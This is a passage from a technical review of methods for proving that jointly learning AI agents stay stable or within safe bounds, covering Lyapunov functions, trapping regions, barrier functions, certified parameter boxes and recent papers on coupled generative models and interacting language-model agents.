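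Moving straight toward an equilibrium fails this test under the standard assumption that P ≠ PPAD, where PPAD is the class of problems that reduce to finding a Nash equilibrium. A single step determines a line that contains the equilibrium, and Biggar and colleagues give a fast algorithm for finding an equilibrium on a line. If the step could be computed quickly, the equilibrium could be too, which would imply P = PPAD.

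Their theorem about certificates covers every kind of rule. If a locally tractable rule converged to a Nash equilibrium in all games and had a Lyapunov function that was quick to compute, anyone could search for an equilibrium by following the rule and watching the function improve. Finding an equilibrium would then be a local search problem, and PPAD would equal the class CLS, which researchers broadly believe to be smaller. So a locally tractable rule that converges in all games is unlikely to have a Lyapunov function that is quick to compute.

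Biggar and colleagues conjecture that, unless P = PPAD, no locally tractable rule converges in every game, whether or not it has a Lyapunov function. They show that one common proof method, which treats the rule as a black box and queries it at a limited number of points, is unlikely to establish this.

### From "no universal rule" to "no certificate"

Each of these theorems concerns either a rule that has to work in many games or a single exceptional game with a demanding definition of convergence. Someone certifying a particular group of agents has a specific game and specific learning rules, so the theorems don't show that learning agents can't be certified.

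If a rule only has to work in Hart and Mas-Colell's three-player game, dx/dt = x* − x takes the players straight to the equilibrium x*, and |x − x*|² certifies the convergence. The theorem rules out only an uncoupled rule that also converges in all the neighbouring games. Hart and Mas-Colell note that uncoupled rules do converge for special families of games, including two-player zero-sum games and two-player potential games. In such a family, a player's own payoffs carry information about the other player's.

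If a given game and learning rule form an asymptotically stable system, the converse theorems guarantee that a Lyapunov function exists under mild conditions. No function can prove convergence for a system that circles forever, as the undamped zero-sum game does.

The theorems matter more to a company that sells the same learning agent to many customers. It does not know which opponents the agent will meet or what they want, so it cannot promise convergence to a Nash equilibrium in every game. It might still promise something weaker, such as convergence to correlated equilibria, which uncoupled rules can guarantee. In a correlated equilibrium, the players' choices may depend on one another as if they had followed a shared signal.

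### Conley's complete Lyapunov functions

A certificate can also apply to a set of states rather than a single point. Charles Conley proved in the 1970s that every continuous dynamical system on a closed and bounded space has a Lyapunov function of this more general kind. Any continuous learning rule for mixed strategies therefore has one.

It relies on a loose notion of repetition called chain recurrence. A point is chain recurrent if the system can return to it with the help of arbitrarily small jumps. More precisely, for every ε > 0 there is a route back to the point that follows the system's own motion for stretches of at least a chosen time, with jumps of at most ε between them. Milionis and colleagues compare this to an adversary who manipulates a computer's rounding errors to make the system appear to cycle. Equilibria, cycles and the points of many chaotic sets are chain recurrent.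 In the disc where everything moves upwards, every point is chain recurrent, because tiny jumps can carry the state back down along the edge.

The chain recurrent points fall into separate components. Conley's theorem guarantees a complete Lyapunov function, which is a continuous function V that is constant on each component, takes different values on different components, and decreases along trajectories everywhere else.

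Suppose, for example, that two agents' strategies circle the origin at a steady speed while their distance r from it follows dr/dt = r(1 − r²). From every start except the origin, the strategies approach the circle r = 1. The function V = (1 − r²)² is 1 at the origin and 0 on the circle, and its rate of change is −4r²(1 − r²)², which is negative everywhere else. V therefore proves that learning converges to the circle, even though the strategies keep moving around it.

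Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2018), in *From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets*, propose using the chain recurrent set instead of the Nash equilibrium to describe the outcome of learning. Biggar and colleagues similarly propose using the attractors of replicator dynamics. They conjecture that a fast algorithm can describe these attractors for any game, which would avoid the computational difficulty of finding an equilibrium.

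Conley's theorem, like the converse theorems, guarantees that a function exists without giving a practical way to find it. The function may also contain no information. In the undamped zero-sum game, restricted to a disc around the equilibrium, every point is fixed or lies on a cycle, and tiny jumps connect neighbouring cycles, so the whole disc is a single component and V is constant. With damping, the equilibrium is the only chain recurrent point, and V is an ordinary Lyapunov function. Between these extremes, we can use V to prove that learning enters a component, but not what the agents do inside it. That is enough for safety only if every strategy in the component is acceptable.

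## Proving that learning stays within bounds without converging

Learning that never converges can still be safe if it stays among acceptable strategies. Czechowski and Oliehoek try to prove that learning never leaves a given set of acceptable joint strategies. Such a proof doesn't require learning to approach an equilibrium, so impossibility theorems such as the one in *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria* (2026) don't rule it out.

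### Trapping regions

The joint strategy x lists the parameters of all the agents, and each learning step moves it to x + γF(x). A closed and bounded set T is a trapping region if this step takes every point of T into the interior of T. Learning that starts in T therefore stays in T, which makes T forward-invariant under the learning dynamics. If T is also convex, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that it contains an equilibrium of the learning rule, although learning may never reach it.

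For small enough steps, checking the boundary is sufficient. The simplest case is a box, which gives each parameter a range. Learning must raise a parameter whenever it is at the bottom of its range and lower it whenever it is at the top.

One of the examples that Czechowski and Oliehoek give is small enough to check by hand. Two firms choose outputs x₁ and x₂ and adjust them by gradient learning on their own profits, which gives

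F₁ = 0.5 − 2x₁ − 0.2x₂ and F₂ = 0.5 − 2x₂ − 0.1x₁.

The box allows x₁ to range from 0.15 to 0.3 and x₂ from 0.1 to 0.3.

| Face of the box | Direction of learning there |
|---|---|
| x₁ = 0.15 | F₁ is at least 0.14, so x₁ rises |
| x₁ = 0.3 | F₁ is at most −0.12, so x₁ falls |
| x₂ = 0.1 | F₂ is at least 0.27, so x₂ rises |
| x₂ = 0.3 | F₂ is at most −0.115, so x₂ falls |

The box is therefore a trapping region for small steps, and neither firm ever stops producing.

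To find out how small the steps must be, let m be the slowest inward speed on any face (here 0.115), M the fastest speed of any parameter in the box (0.285), and L a Lipschitz constant of F (4.3). Within a distance m/L of a face, learning still points inwards. A single step moves a parameter by at most γM, so it could cross a face only from within that distance. No step can cross if γM < m/L, which means

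γ < m/(LM).

For the two firms, the limit is about 0.094.

Because of the inward margin, the guarantee also covers learners that use noisy data, as long as the noise is bounded. If each firm's estimate of its gradient is wrong by up to e, the same argument works with m − e in place of m and M + e in place of M. With e = 0.05, the limit on γ falls to about 0.045.

### Two learners that circle each other

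The main theoretical example in the paper has two learners with one parameter each, ψ and θ, and losses

ψ⁴ + εψθ and θ⁴ − εψθ.

It is a simplified model of a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces imitations and another tries to detect them. The terms in ε set the learners against each other, and the fourth powers pull both parameters towards zero. Gradient learning gives

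F₁ = −4ψ³ − εθ and F₂ = −4θ³ + εψ.

Consider the square in which both parameters lie between −r and r. On the face ψ = r, F₁ is largest at θ = −r, where it equals −r(4r² − ε). This is negative exactly when ε < 4r², and by symmetry the other three faces give the same condition. The threshold for ε is therefore 0.04 when r = 0.1 and 0.16 when r = 0.2.

The table compares this with the results Czechowski and Oliehoek report from their verification program. The last column, which is not in their paper, shows their formula evaluated at the exact values of m and M, with L = 12r² + ε.

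| r | ε | Reported result | Reported limit on γ | Limit from exact values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | success | 0.0046 | 4.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | success | 0.0079 | 2.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.03 | success | 0.0017 | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 0.04 | success | 10⁻¹⁷ | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | failure | – | – |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | success | 0.019 | 0.99 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | success | 0.00046 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 0.15 | success | 0.00020 | 0.051 |
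| 0.2 | 0.20 | failure | – | – |

All but one of the reported results agree with the threshold. The exception is r = 0.1 and ε = 0.04, where the inward speed is exactly zero at a corner, so the square is not a trapping region for any step size. The success reported there, with a limit of 10⁻¹⁷, is probably due to rounding error, which is about that size. The other reported limits are valid but far stricter than necessary. The program calculated them from intermediate quantities that may have been loose bounds.

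### Whether a Lyapunov function exists

Czechowski and Oliehoek say that a Lyapunov function is impossible for these two learners, because learning does not converge. That is too strong, as a calculation missing from their paper shows. In continuous time, V = ψ² + θ² changes at the rate

dV/dt = −8(ψ⁴ + θ⁴),

which is negative everywhere except at the equilibrium (0, 0). V is therefore an ordinary Lyapunov function, and learning converges from every start.

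With a fixed step γ, the new value of V is

(1 + γ²ε²)V − 8γ(ψ⁴ + θ⁴) + smaller terms.

Very close to the equilibrium, the fourth powers are negligible and V grows, so learning cannot converge to the equilibrium. Czechowski and Oliehoek also prove this, but their proof gives the growth factor as 1 + γε instead of 1 + γ²ε². The correct factor leads to the same conclusion but a much slower drift. With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, V grows by one part in a million per step and takes about 690,000 steps to double.

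Further out, the damping wins. Averaged around a circle of radius R, ψ⁴ + θ⁴ equals ¾R⁴, so growth and damping balance when γ²ε²R² = 6γR⁴. The learners therefore end up circling at a radius of roughly

R = ε√(γ/6),

or about 0.004 for these values.

The average gives only an estimate, but the function V = ψ² + θ² can be used to prove a bound. Since ψ⁴ + θ⁴ is never less than V²/2, V falls wherever it exceeds about γε²/4. With the smaller terms included, V falls at every point of the square with r = 0.2 that is more than 0.0051 from the equilibrium, and no step from within that distance leads outside it. Learning that starts in the square therefore enters the ball of radius 0.0051 around the equilibrium and stays there. This is a tighter bound than the trapping square gives, which is only that each parameter stays between −0.2 and 0.2.

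The square gives a weaker result because the learners' circular motion carries them out through its corners whenever r is below √ε/2, or about 0.158. A much smaller disc can trap them because it has no corners. Czechowski and Oliehoek also give a condition for sets with other smooth boundaries, which is that F must point inwards everywhere on the boundary.

Even when learning cycles or behaves chaotically, Conley's theorem provides a Lyapunov function that decreases outside the recurrent set. *α-Rank* (2019) describes every game as a potential game in this looser sense. Trapping regions have a practical advantage because one can check whether a box is a trapping region without finding such a function.

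### Proving the boundary condition

If F has a formula and a known Lipschitz constant L, a program can prove the boundary condition by branch and bound. It evaluates F at the centre of a face. If F points outwards there, the box is not a trapping region. If F points inwards faster than L times half the diameter of the face, it points inwards on the whole face. Otherwise the program halves the face across its longest side and tests each half the same way.

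For the two learners with r = 0.1 and ε = 0.02, we can take L = 0.15. At the centre of the face ψ = 0.1, F₁ is −0.004, but it could change by up to 0.015 between there and the ends, so checking the centre alone doesn't prove that F₁ is negative on the whole face. Three rounds of halving leave six pieces, each small enough for the check at its centre to prove that F₁ is negative throughout the piece. If F is exactly tangent to the boundary somewhere, as at ε = 0.04, the program may never finish.

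Czechowski and Oliehoek estimate that the computation for N parameters is on the order of N·log(L/2m)^(N−1), but this is too low. The logarithm is the number of times the program has to halve each side, and k halvings produce 2ᵏ slices, so the worst-case number of pieces per face is closer to (L/2m)^(N−1). The table shows the difference when each side needs seven halvings.

| Parameters | Pieces per face, stated bound | Pieces per face, from 128 slices per side |
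|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 128 |
| 4 | 343 | 2.1 million |
| 10 | 40 million | 9 × 10¹⁸ |

The paper acknowledges that the computation required grows exponentially with the number of parameters, N. Checking only the boundary of the box removes one dimension, but the box has 2N faces. With 128 slices per side, this reduces the computation by a factor of 16 for four parameters and doesn't reduce it for 64 or more.

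Bounding F over a whole face at once takes less computation. *Forward Invariance in Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) does this for controllers, using one evaluation of a larger system that tracks all the faces. *Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs* (2024) trains controllers to pass the same kind of test. For the two learners, simple interval arithmetic gives the exact worst value of F on each face, so four calculations replace all the splitting. With more complicated learning rules, the bounds on F can be too loose to show whether learning stays inside the region.

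Czechowski and Oliehoek suggest keeping the number of parameters small by retraining only the last layer of a large network, or by exploiting symmetry between agents. But even a last layer with 64 inputs and four outputs has 256 weights.

### The traffic lights

For the four traffic lights described earlier, Czechowski and Oliehoek could only sample the learning rule. The permitted region is a box with eight faces. They tested 125 points on each face, and the rule pointed inwards at all 1,000.

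The test took about half an hour on 32 processors, while 500 steps of a single learning run took about eight hours on one processor. The test finished sooner because its samples could run in parallel, whereas each learning step depends on the one before. The test used about 16 processor-hours in total, twice as much as the run, but it gives evidence about every starting point in the region over any number of steps, while the run covers only one starting point for 500 steps.

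They conclude from the test that no learning run will leave the region, but their own theorem shows that a proof must also cover the points between samples. The samples form a grid with five points in each direction. If the grid includes the edges, neighbouring points are 5 seconds apart, and some points of a face are about 4.3 seconds from the nearest sample. The Lipschitz constant of F would then have to be less than the slowest sampled inward speed divided by 4.3.

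Nobody knows this Lipschitz constant. Czechowski and Oliehoek expect the waiting time to vary continuously with the green time, but they cannot derive this from the simulator, and continuity would not guarantee that the constant exists. Each junction estimates its gradient by changing its green time by 0.1 seconds and dividing the change in waiting time by 0.1. If the extra tenth of a second lets one more car through, the waiting time may change abruptly, and dividing by 0.1 makes that change ten times larger. Without the constant, nobody can show that their step size of 10⁻⁶ is small enough either.

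More samples would help, but the computing time rises quickly. Halving the spacing would require 729 points per face and about 93 processor-hours in total. For ten junctions, the original spacing would require 39 million samples. At just under a minute each, these would take about 70 processor-years, even if the larger network were no slower to simulate.

### Barrier functions on strategies

A barrier function can also take the agents' strategies as its input. Trapping regions and barrier functions both rest on Nagumo's theorem, under which a set is forward-invariant in continuous time if the motion at every boundary point is inward or along the boundary. A trapping region requires strictly inward motion, which leaves a margin for discrete steps. A barrier function adds a condition inside the set that limits how fast the strategies may approach the boundary.

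*Safe Distributed Generalized Nash Equilibrium Seeking via Control Barrier Functions* (Meng, Li and Pavel, 2026) uses this condition to design a learning rule for players who share a constraint, such as the capacity of a power line. What one player may do therefore depends on what the others do. Each player follows its own gradient plus a correction, which it calculates by solving a small optimisation problem.

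To illustrate the correction in a simplified case, suppose two players each want 1 unit of a resource, but together they may use only 1. Under plain gradient learning, player i's use xᵢ follows dxᵢ/dt = 1 − xᵢ, so their total use s changes at the rate 2 − s and exceeds the limit. Suppose the barrier condition is ds/dt ≤ 2(1 − s). The smallest equal correction that satisfies it subtracts s/2 from each player's rate. Then ds/dt = 2(1 − s), so s approaches 1 without exceeding it, and each player ends up with half a unit.

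Meng and colleagues prove that the strategies never violate the constraint and converge to an equilibrium of the constrained game, assuming that the game is strongly monotone and that the players exchange messages with their neighbours. Their proof covers continuous time. *Anytime Solvers for Variational Inequalities* (2023) develops a related method and leaves discrete steps to future work. In the simplified case, the total can overshoot the limit if the step size is above ½.

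The main difference is that this method needs the agents to cooperate by replacing their learning rules, while checking for a trapping region works with the rules they already use. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium* (2024) also constrains learning, but it keeps a set of world states invariant rather than a set of policies.

### Clipping updates to a certified box

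An agent can also keep its parameters inside a box by clipping them. After each update, it moves any parameter that has left its range back to the nearest permitted value. This works with any learning rule and any step size. A proof must still show that every policy in the box is acceptable.

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, look for the largest region around a model's current parameters in which every model meets a given requirement. A larger region leaves more room to learn new tasks. They tested the method on image classifiers and language tasks such as detecting hate speech. If the requirement concerns average performance on a distribution of inputs, they have to estimate it from samples, so the guarantee is probabilistic.

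*SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) applies the idea to reinforcement learning. After someone labels the unsafe actions in each state, the program looks for a large box of parameters in which the policy's total probability of choosing a safe action exceeds k/(k + 1) at every state that has an unsafe action. Here k is the number of safe actions in that state. At least one safe action then has a probability above 1/(k + 1), while every unsafe action is below that, so an agent that always takes its most probable action will choose a safe one.

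The agents were trained to cross a frozen lake without falling into holes, then retrained on a lake with the holes in different places. The table shows how safe the retrained agents still were on the first lake, averaged over ten runs.

| Retraining method | States with a safe choice, of those with an unsafe action | Safe crossings of the first lake |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 88% | 10% |
| Penalty for changing important parameters | 94% | 60% |
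| Clipping to the certified box | 100% | 100% |

All three methods solved the second lake every time. On larger lakes, clipping slightly reduced performance on the new task. The proof requires a finite list of states and covers only the first lake.

Both papers deal with single models, but clipping extends to groups of agents. If every agent clips its own parameters, the joint parameters stay in the combined box no matter how the agents learn. The proof then has to cover every combination of policies in that box. For the pricing programs that keep k₁ and k₂ at or below 0.95, a single Lyapunov function covers them all.

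The traffic lights could likewise clip their green times to between 20 and 40 seconds, which wouldn't require 1,000 samples. A trapping region is more useful when nobody can make the agents clip. Czechowski and Oliehoek imagine a road authority that checks the learning algorithms of automated road users before approving them. A trapping region also shows that learning turns back before it reaches the limits, whereas a clipped agent may stay at one.

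### Learned certificates for learning dynamics

No published work appears to have trained a neural network to represent an invariant set or barrier function for the joint learning dynamics of several agents. Existing proofs use sets and functions that people chose. *Chaos persists in large-scale multi-agent learning despite adaptive learning rates* (2023) proves by hand that learning stays within an interval even though it is chaotic. *Agentic Markets* (2025) uses a sublevel set of a Lyapunov function to estimate which starting strategies lead to a given equilibrium. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) identifies cycles that attract nearby strategies.

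Another group of methods bounds the parameters that training could reach. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) does this for one learner over a fixed number of steps, when someone may have altered the training data. Errors in these bounds accumulate with each step, and *MIBP-Cert* (2024) explains that they can grow without limit even when training converges. It avoids this by calculating each update exactly, which takes much more computation.

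For example, suppose a program tracks the two circling learners by recording only a range for each parameter, starting with −0.005 to 0.005, with ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.01. The ranges don't capture how ψ and θ move together, so they widen by about 0.1% per step at first, even though the learners stay close to the equilibrium. The ranges level off at about ±0.158, the size above which squares become trapping regions, if the program handles the cubic terms exactly, but grow without limit if it treats ψ and ψ³ as unrelated. A trapping region avoids this build-up because its proof covers only a single step.

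Existing tools could in principle learn such regions. Song and colleagues' method, which trains a reversible network to turn an invariant set into a box, works on any rule that maps one state to the next, provided the verifier can analyse the rule. A learning step x + γF(x) is such a rule if F has a formula. But F usually contains the gradients of the agents' payoffs, so the verifier would have to bound those as well.

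The number of parameters is a greater obstacle. Song and colleagues tested systems with two to six state variables. For the six-variable aircraft model, the sets they found had only about 0.02% of the volume that experts suggested. Two agents with ten trainable weights each already have twenty parameters.

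## What has been proved about AI models that adapt together

Large AI models have billions of weights, far more than the verifiers and trapping regions described so far can handle. Proofs about groups of such models are therefore about simplified equations, and their usefulness depends on how accurately those equations describe the models.

*Joint Lyapunov Certificates for K-Agent Generative AI Governance* (Nagaraj, 2026) comes closest to a certificate for joint learning. Nagaraj considers an institution running K AI models that keep updating themselves and affect one another through shared training data, reward signals or components. Risk managers usually check each model separately, but Nagaraj works out when the whole group is stable.

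### The coupled equation and its threshold

Let Wₖ be a list of numbers that describes model k, such as the weights of a small add-on component. The models follow

dWₖ = [−αWₖ + γ Σⱼ Aₖⱼ(Φ − Wⱼ)] dt + σ dBₖ.

The first term pulls each model towards zero at rate α. The second is the coupling, where Φ is a shared target, γ is the coupling strength, and Aₖⱼ is model j's share of the influence on model k. These shares are never negative and add up to 1 for each k, and no model influences itself. The last term is random noise of constant size.

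The Lyapunov function is V = ½ Σ|Wₖ|², half the sum of all the squared weights. Without coupling, its expected value falls at a rate of 2α towards a floor set by the noise. Two models are enough to show how coupling can reverse this. Without noise, and with Φ = 0, they follow

dW₁/dt = −αW₁ − γW₂

dW₂/dt = −αW₂ − γW₁.

The sum of the weights shrinks at rate α + γ, but their difference shrinks at rate α − γ, so it grows if γ exceeds α. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.2, weights that start at 1.1 and 0.9 reach about 0.74 and −0.74 after 20 units of time.

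For a larger group, the component of the weights along an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue ν decays at rate α + γν. The group is therefore stable exactly when γ is below

γ* = α/|λmin(A)|,

where λmin(A) is the most negative eigenvalue. V proves slightly less. Its rate of change depends only on the symmetric part of A, which is (A + Aᵀ)/2, so it certifies stability only when γ is below α divided by the size of that matrix's most negative eigenvalue. For five models with α = 0.10, the limits on γ are as follows.

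| Network | Exact threshold | Threshold in simulations | Certified by V up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete: each model responds equally to all the others | 0.40 | 0.404 | 0.40 |
| Ring: each responds to two neighbours | 0.124 | 0.120 | 0.124 |
| Star: four models respond to a hub, and the hub to all four | 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.08 |

Nagaraj concludes that an institution could quadruple the coupling it can tolerate by replacing a central hub with a complete network. The ring's small advantage over the star disappears when the number of models is even, because the ring's most negative eigenvalue is then −1. Six models in a ring therefore have a threshold of 0.10, the same as a star.

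The gap between 0.08 and 0.10 for the star comes from the choice of V. A Lyapunov function that counts the hub's squared weights four times closes the gap by certifying every γ below 0.10, though this calculation is not in the paper. The function W did the same for the pricing programs by weighting the two prices differently. With V, the gap is wider in larger stars. When 100 models surround the hub, V certifies stability only up to about 0.02, while the exact threshold is still 0.10.

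The paper contradicts itself about this gap. It warns against a test based on the spectral radius, the largest absolute value of any eigenvalue, because the test would pass some unstable couplings of the star. But the spectral radius of the star's matrix is 1, so the test would pass every γ below 0.10, and all of these are stable by the paper's own theorem. For γ between 0.08 and 0.10, V rises from some states, but the system still settles. No matrix of the permitted kind has an eigenvalue with a real part below −1, so every network is stable for any γ below α.

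### A daily proof that cannot fail

If γ is below the certified threshold, V is under control at every possible set of weights, in the sense that its expected rate of change is at most −aV + β for suitable constants a and β. Nagaraj points out that if an institution offered a regulator a daily proof of this inequality at the models' current weights, the proof would therefore add no information.

Weights that have grown out of control would even pass the test more easily. For a single model with α = 0.1, the expected rate of change is −0.2V + β. If the test requires at most −0.1V + β, the model passes with 0.1V to spare, so the margin is largest when the weights are largest. The test always passes because it calculates the rate of change from the declared equation instead of measuring it.

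Nagaraj instead proposes proving that γ is below the certified threshold, once for each configuration of the models. If the institution wants to keep the matrix A secret, it can use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a fact about secret data is true without revealing the data. Each day, the institution can also compare the observed V with its expected range, a test that can fail. Nagaraj still recommends the daily proof later in the paper. The zero-knowledge proof shows only that A satisfies the inequality, not that A describes how the models actually influence one another.

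The paper also includes a simulation meant to show that joint monitoring catches what individual monitoring misses. Ten uncoupled models all receive the same hidden push, which raises the average V of each by about two-thirds. The joint alarm, set at 1.5 times the normal level, goes off, but none of the individual alarms do, because they are set at twice the normal level. If the individual alarms had also been set at 1.5 times, nine of the ten would have gone off. Joint monitoring does have a real advantage, because adding up V across many models averages out their noise.

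### Which way the coupling pushes

Nagaraj acknowledges most of the paper's limits. Every model has the same quadratic loss, which is lowest when all the weights are zero, although a generative model with those weights would be useless. The simulations ran the equation itself, so they confirm the algebra but provide no evidence about trained models. Nagaraj suggests treating Wₖ as a short summary of a model and testing whether that summary approximately follows the equation.

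The direction of the coupling is a more serious problem. The text describes each model as pulled towards the others' weights, but Wⱼ has a minus sign in the equation, so a model with large positive weights pushes the others towards negative ones.

Suppose that the coupling did pull the models together, through the term γ Σⱼ Aₖⱼ(Wⱼ − Wₖ). By a calculation made here, the component with eigenvalue ν then decays at rate

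α + γ(1 − ν).

No eigenvalue of A has a real part above 1, so every component decays at rate α or faster, and no coupling strength can destabilise the group. With two models, the sum of their weights shrinks at rate α and the difference at rate α + 2γ. The largest |Wₖ| is a Lyapunov function for every network, because an average of the other models' weights cannot exceed the largest of them in magnitude. The thresholds in the table therefore no longer apply, and there is no longer a reason to replace the hub.

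A strong pull can still make the models unstable if they update in discrete steps. If two models with α = 0.1 update once per unit of time and γ is above 0.95, they overshoot each other by more at every step.

The equation does not show whether a given group of models will grow apart or alike. Models might push one another apart if they compete for the same customers, but they are more likely to grow alike if they learn from one another's outputs.

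### Models that train on each other's outputs

AI models now produce much of the text and many of the images online, and developers train new models on material from the internet. In *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026) study models that retrain in rounds, each on a mixture of its own real data and synthetic data that the models produced in the previous round.

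For example, suppose two models each estimate a single average. The first has real data that average 0, and the second has real data that average 10. Each gives equal weight to its real data and to the other's latest output, so their estimates θ₁ and θ₂ follow

θ₁(next) = (0 + θ₂)/2 and θ₂(next) = (10 + θ₁)/2.

The estimates settle at about 3.3 and 6.7, and their distance from these values halves each round. Learning is stable, but the gap between the models shrinks to a third of its original size. The variance of the estimates is a ninth of the variance in the real data, which equals the upper limit that Wei, Zhang and Zhang derive for networks of this kind.

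Their stability theorem is a small-gain condition. Let βᵢ measure how strongly model i's retraining amplifies a small change in the models whose output it uses, and let wᵢⱼ be the share of its synthetic data that comes from model j. If the matrix with entries βᵢwᵢⱼ has a spectral radius below 1, retraining converges to the equilibrium from any starting point close enough to it. Each model's shares add up to 1, so the condition holds for any network in which every βᵢ is below 1. In the example, both βᵢ are ½. The theorem assumes that an equilibrium exists and that each model's loss is well behaved near it.

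Wei, Zhang and Zhang also retrained four image generators on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. In each round, every generator produced 10,000 images and then trained on 10,000 real and synthetic images. In all four networks they tried, image quality fell as the synthetic share rose. When the generators had real images of different classes, denser networks generally lost diversity faster. These results match the direction of the theory's predictions but do not test the exact threshold.

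*What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (Vu, Reeves and Wenger, 2025) proves for linear regression that a model can learn from other models' outputs what it could not learn from its own data. Under suitable conditions on the data, the errors stay bounded as long as each update includes some of the original real data. If the updates use only synthetic data, the variance of the estimates grows in every generation.

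They then fine-tuned three copies of OPT-350m, a small language model, on different sets of science and mathematics questions, and retrained them for 15 generations. Without synthetic data, each model did worse on the others' subjects. On one subject, for example, a model had a loss of about 3, compared with about 2 for the specialist. When half the data was synthetic, the first model's loss fell to about 2. The models became better at one another's subjects and more alike.

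Models that adapt together can also fail by converging. *Convergence Dynamics and Stabilization Strategies of Co-Evolving Generative Models* (2025) studies a text model and an image model that train on each other's outputs. If the image model stays fixed while the text model keeps updating, the text model converges to producing the same text every time, unless the image model treats all texts alike. The proof uses the convergence theorem for martingales, which are random processes whose expected next value equals their current value.

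### Language models that exchange messages

Language models can change one another's behaviour even when their weights stay fixed, because each responds to what the others write. In *Interaction Creates Dynamical AI Behavior Absent in Isolation*, Li, Huo and Johnson (2026) ran two identical copies of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, for 200 rounds with each of ten random seeds. A program labelled each output as either a failed response (D) or not.

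Each copy alone produced D outputs in about 4% of rounds. When one copy received the other's messages but sent none back, its rate rose to about 25%, while the sender's stayed near 4%. When each received the other's messages, both rates rose. Recorded messages from a third copy had about the same effect as messages from a live sender, but giving the receiver more of its own past output had very little effect. Testing each copy alone would not have shown these increases.

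In *Stochastic Dynamics of Generative AI*, Krishnamurthy, Zhang and Snow (2026) prove a convergence result for larger groups of agents that answer a shared question. At each step, one randomly chosen agent reads its neighbours' answers and writes a new one. The paper reduces the group's state to the shares of agents whose answers are correct, wrong or "don't know", and assumes that these shares alone determine the average probabilities of moving from one type of answer to another.

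Two conditions together guarantee that a large group of agents approaches the same equilibrium from any starting point. First, every agent must have a probability of at least ε of giving each type of answer at its next turn, whatever the current shares of each type in the group. Second, the Lipschitz constant L, which measures how strongly those shares affect the probabilities, must be below 3ε. The system then contracts at a rate of at least 3ε − L.

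The first condition also implies a minimum error rate. If every agent always has at least a 10% chance of answering wrongly, at least 10% of the group is wrong at equilibrium. *Information Diffusion and Preferential Attachment in a Network of Large Language Models* (Jain, Krishnamurthy and Zhang, 2025) gives conditions under which a state where every agent is truthful is stable, but only for starting points near that state.

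When agents copy one another strongly, a group can have several stable outcomes. Suppose that there are only right and wrong answers, and each agent reads three others at random. It adopts the majority's answer with probability 0.9 and the opposite with probability 0.1. If a share q of the group is correct, the next answer is correct with probability

0.1 + 0.8(3q² − 2q³).

A large group that starts with more than half its agents correct approaches 85% correct, and one that starts with fewer than half approaches 15%. Both outcomes are asymptotically stable, and each has its own Lyapunov function, so a proof of stability doesn't show that most agents will end up correct.

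Averaging over many runs can hide such a split. In the majority example, groups that start at exactly 50% would drift by chance to 85% or 15%. Their average would stay near 50%, although hardly any group would still be there. *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (2026) fits an equation to agents' choices of whom to connect with, and compares the equation's predictions with the average of 50 simulations.

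### What a certificate for language-model agents would need

The state in a certificate for language-model agents must include their weights, stored memories and the messages they have exchanged. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) derives Lyapunov conditions for a single agent in a feedback loop and leaves groups to future work. It notes as a difficulty that the conditions for a group may depend on learning rates and switching rules that different agents control.

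A low-dimensional summary, such as the share of correct answers, makes the state small enough for a verifier. But a certificate for the summary is valid only if the summary's present value determines its next value, or at least limits it. Suppose five agents form a star, the four outer agents copy the hub, and only one agent starts out correct, so the share of correct answers is 20%. After the outer agents update, the share is 100% if the correct agent was the hub and 0% if it was an outer agent.

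An average can also look stable while the agents diverge. In the example with two models at 0.74 and −0.74, the average weight fell from 1 to almost zero while the difference between the models grew sevenfold. A count of messages leaves out their order, which can affect a model's answers. Li, Huo and Johnson gave GPT-2 the same five questions in two orders. It generated the answer that vaccines are bad when the question of whether they are bad came last, and that they are good when that question came first.

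The certificate also needs a usable model of how the state changes. One option is to assume a convenient property. *AOI* (2025) gives a Lyapunov proof for a system of language-model agents that assumes each step shrinks the distance e from a desired state, apart from a bounded error:

e(next) ≤ a·e + ε, with a below 1.

As with any bounded disturbance, e then ends up at or below a fixed limit, here ε/(1 − a). But the proof assumes the property that a certificate is supposed to establish.

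Language models may lack this property. If two next words are almost equally probable, a tiny change in the input can alter which one the model outputs, and every later message can then differ. *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions* (2026) reports this instability in committees of language models, even when the software is deterministic. It does not claim that every committee is unstable or that the behaviour is mathematically chaotic. *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation* (2026) notes that repeating a run exactly shows that it is reproducible, not that it is stable under small changes, and that a different transcript need not lead to a different decision.

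A summary is most useful for defining a safe set that people can measure, such as "at most 20% of answers to the test questions are wrong". Krishnamurthy and colleagues can classify their agents' answers because they know the right ones. In ordinary use the right answers are often unknown, so the safe set would have to rely on a classifier that makes mistakes. The monitor that stopped the robot arm needed only a barrier function's values and no model of the system. A similar monitor could therefore track a summary of a group of agents, but it would detect only problems that change the summary.

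No summary can show that the agents should settle. The text model that repeats itself and the group that is 15% correct have both settled. For agents that should keep learning, staying within an acceptable set of states is usually a better goal than reaching an equilibrium, but somebody has to decide which states are acceptable.

### The debate over formal guarantees

Researchers disagree about whether proofs of this kind can make advanced AI safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes that an AI system should have a quantitative safety guarantee based on three components: a world model that describes how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification that defines what is acceptable, and a verifier that shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model. Barrier certificates have the same structure, with the rule g as the world model and the unsafe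 set as the specification.

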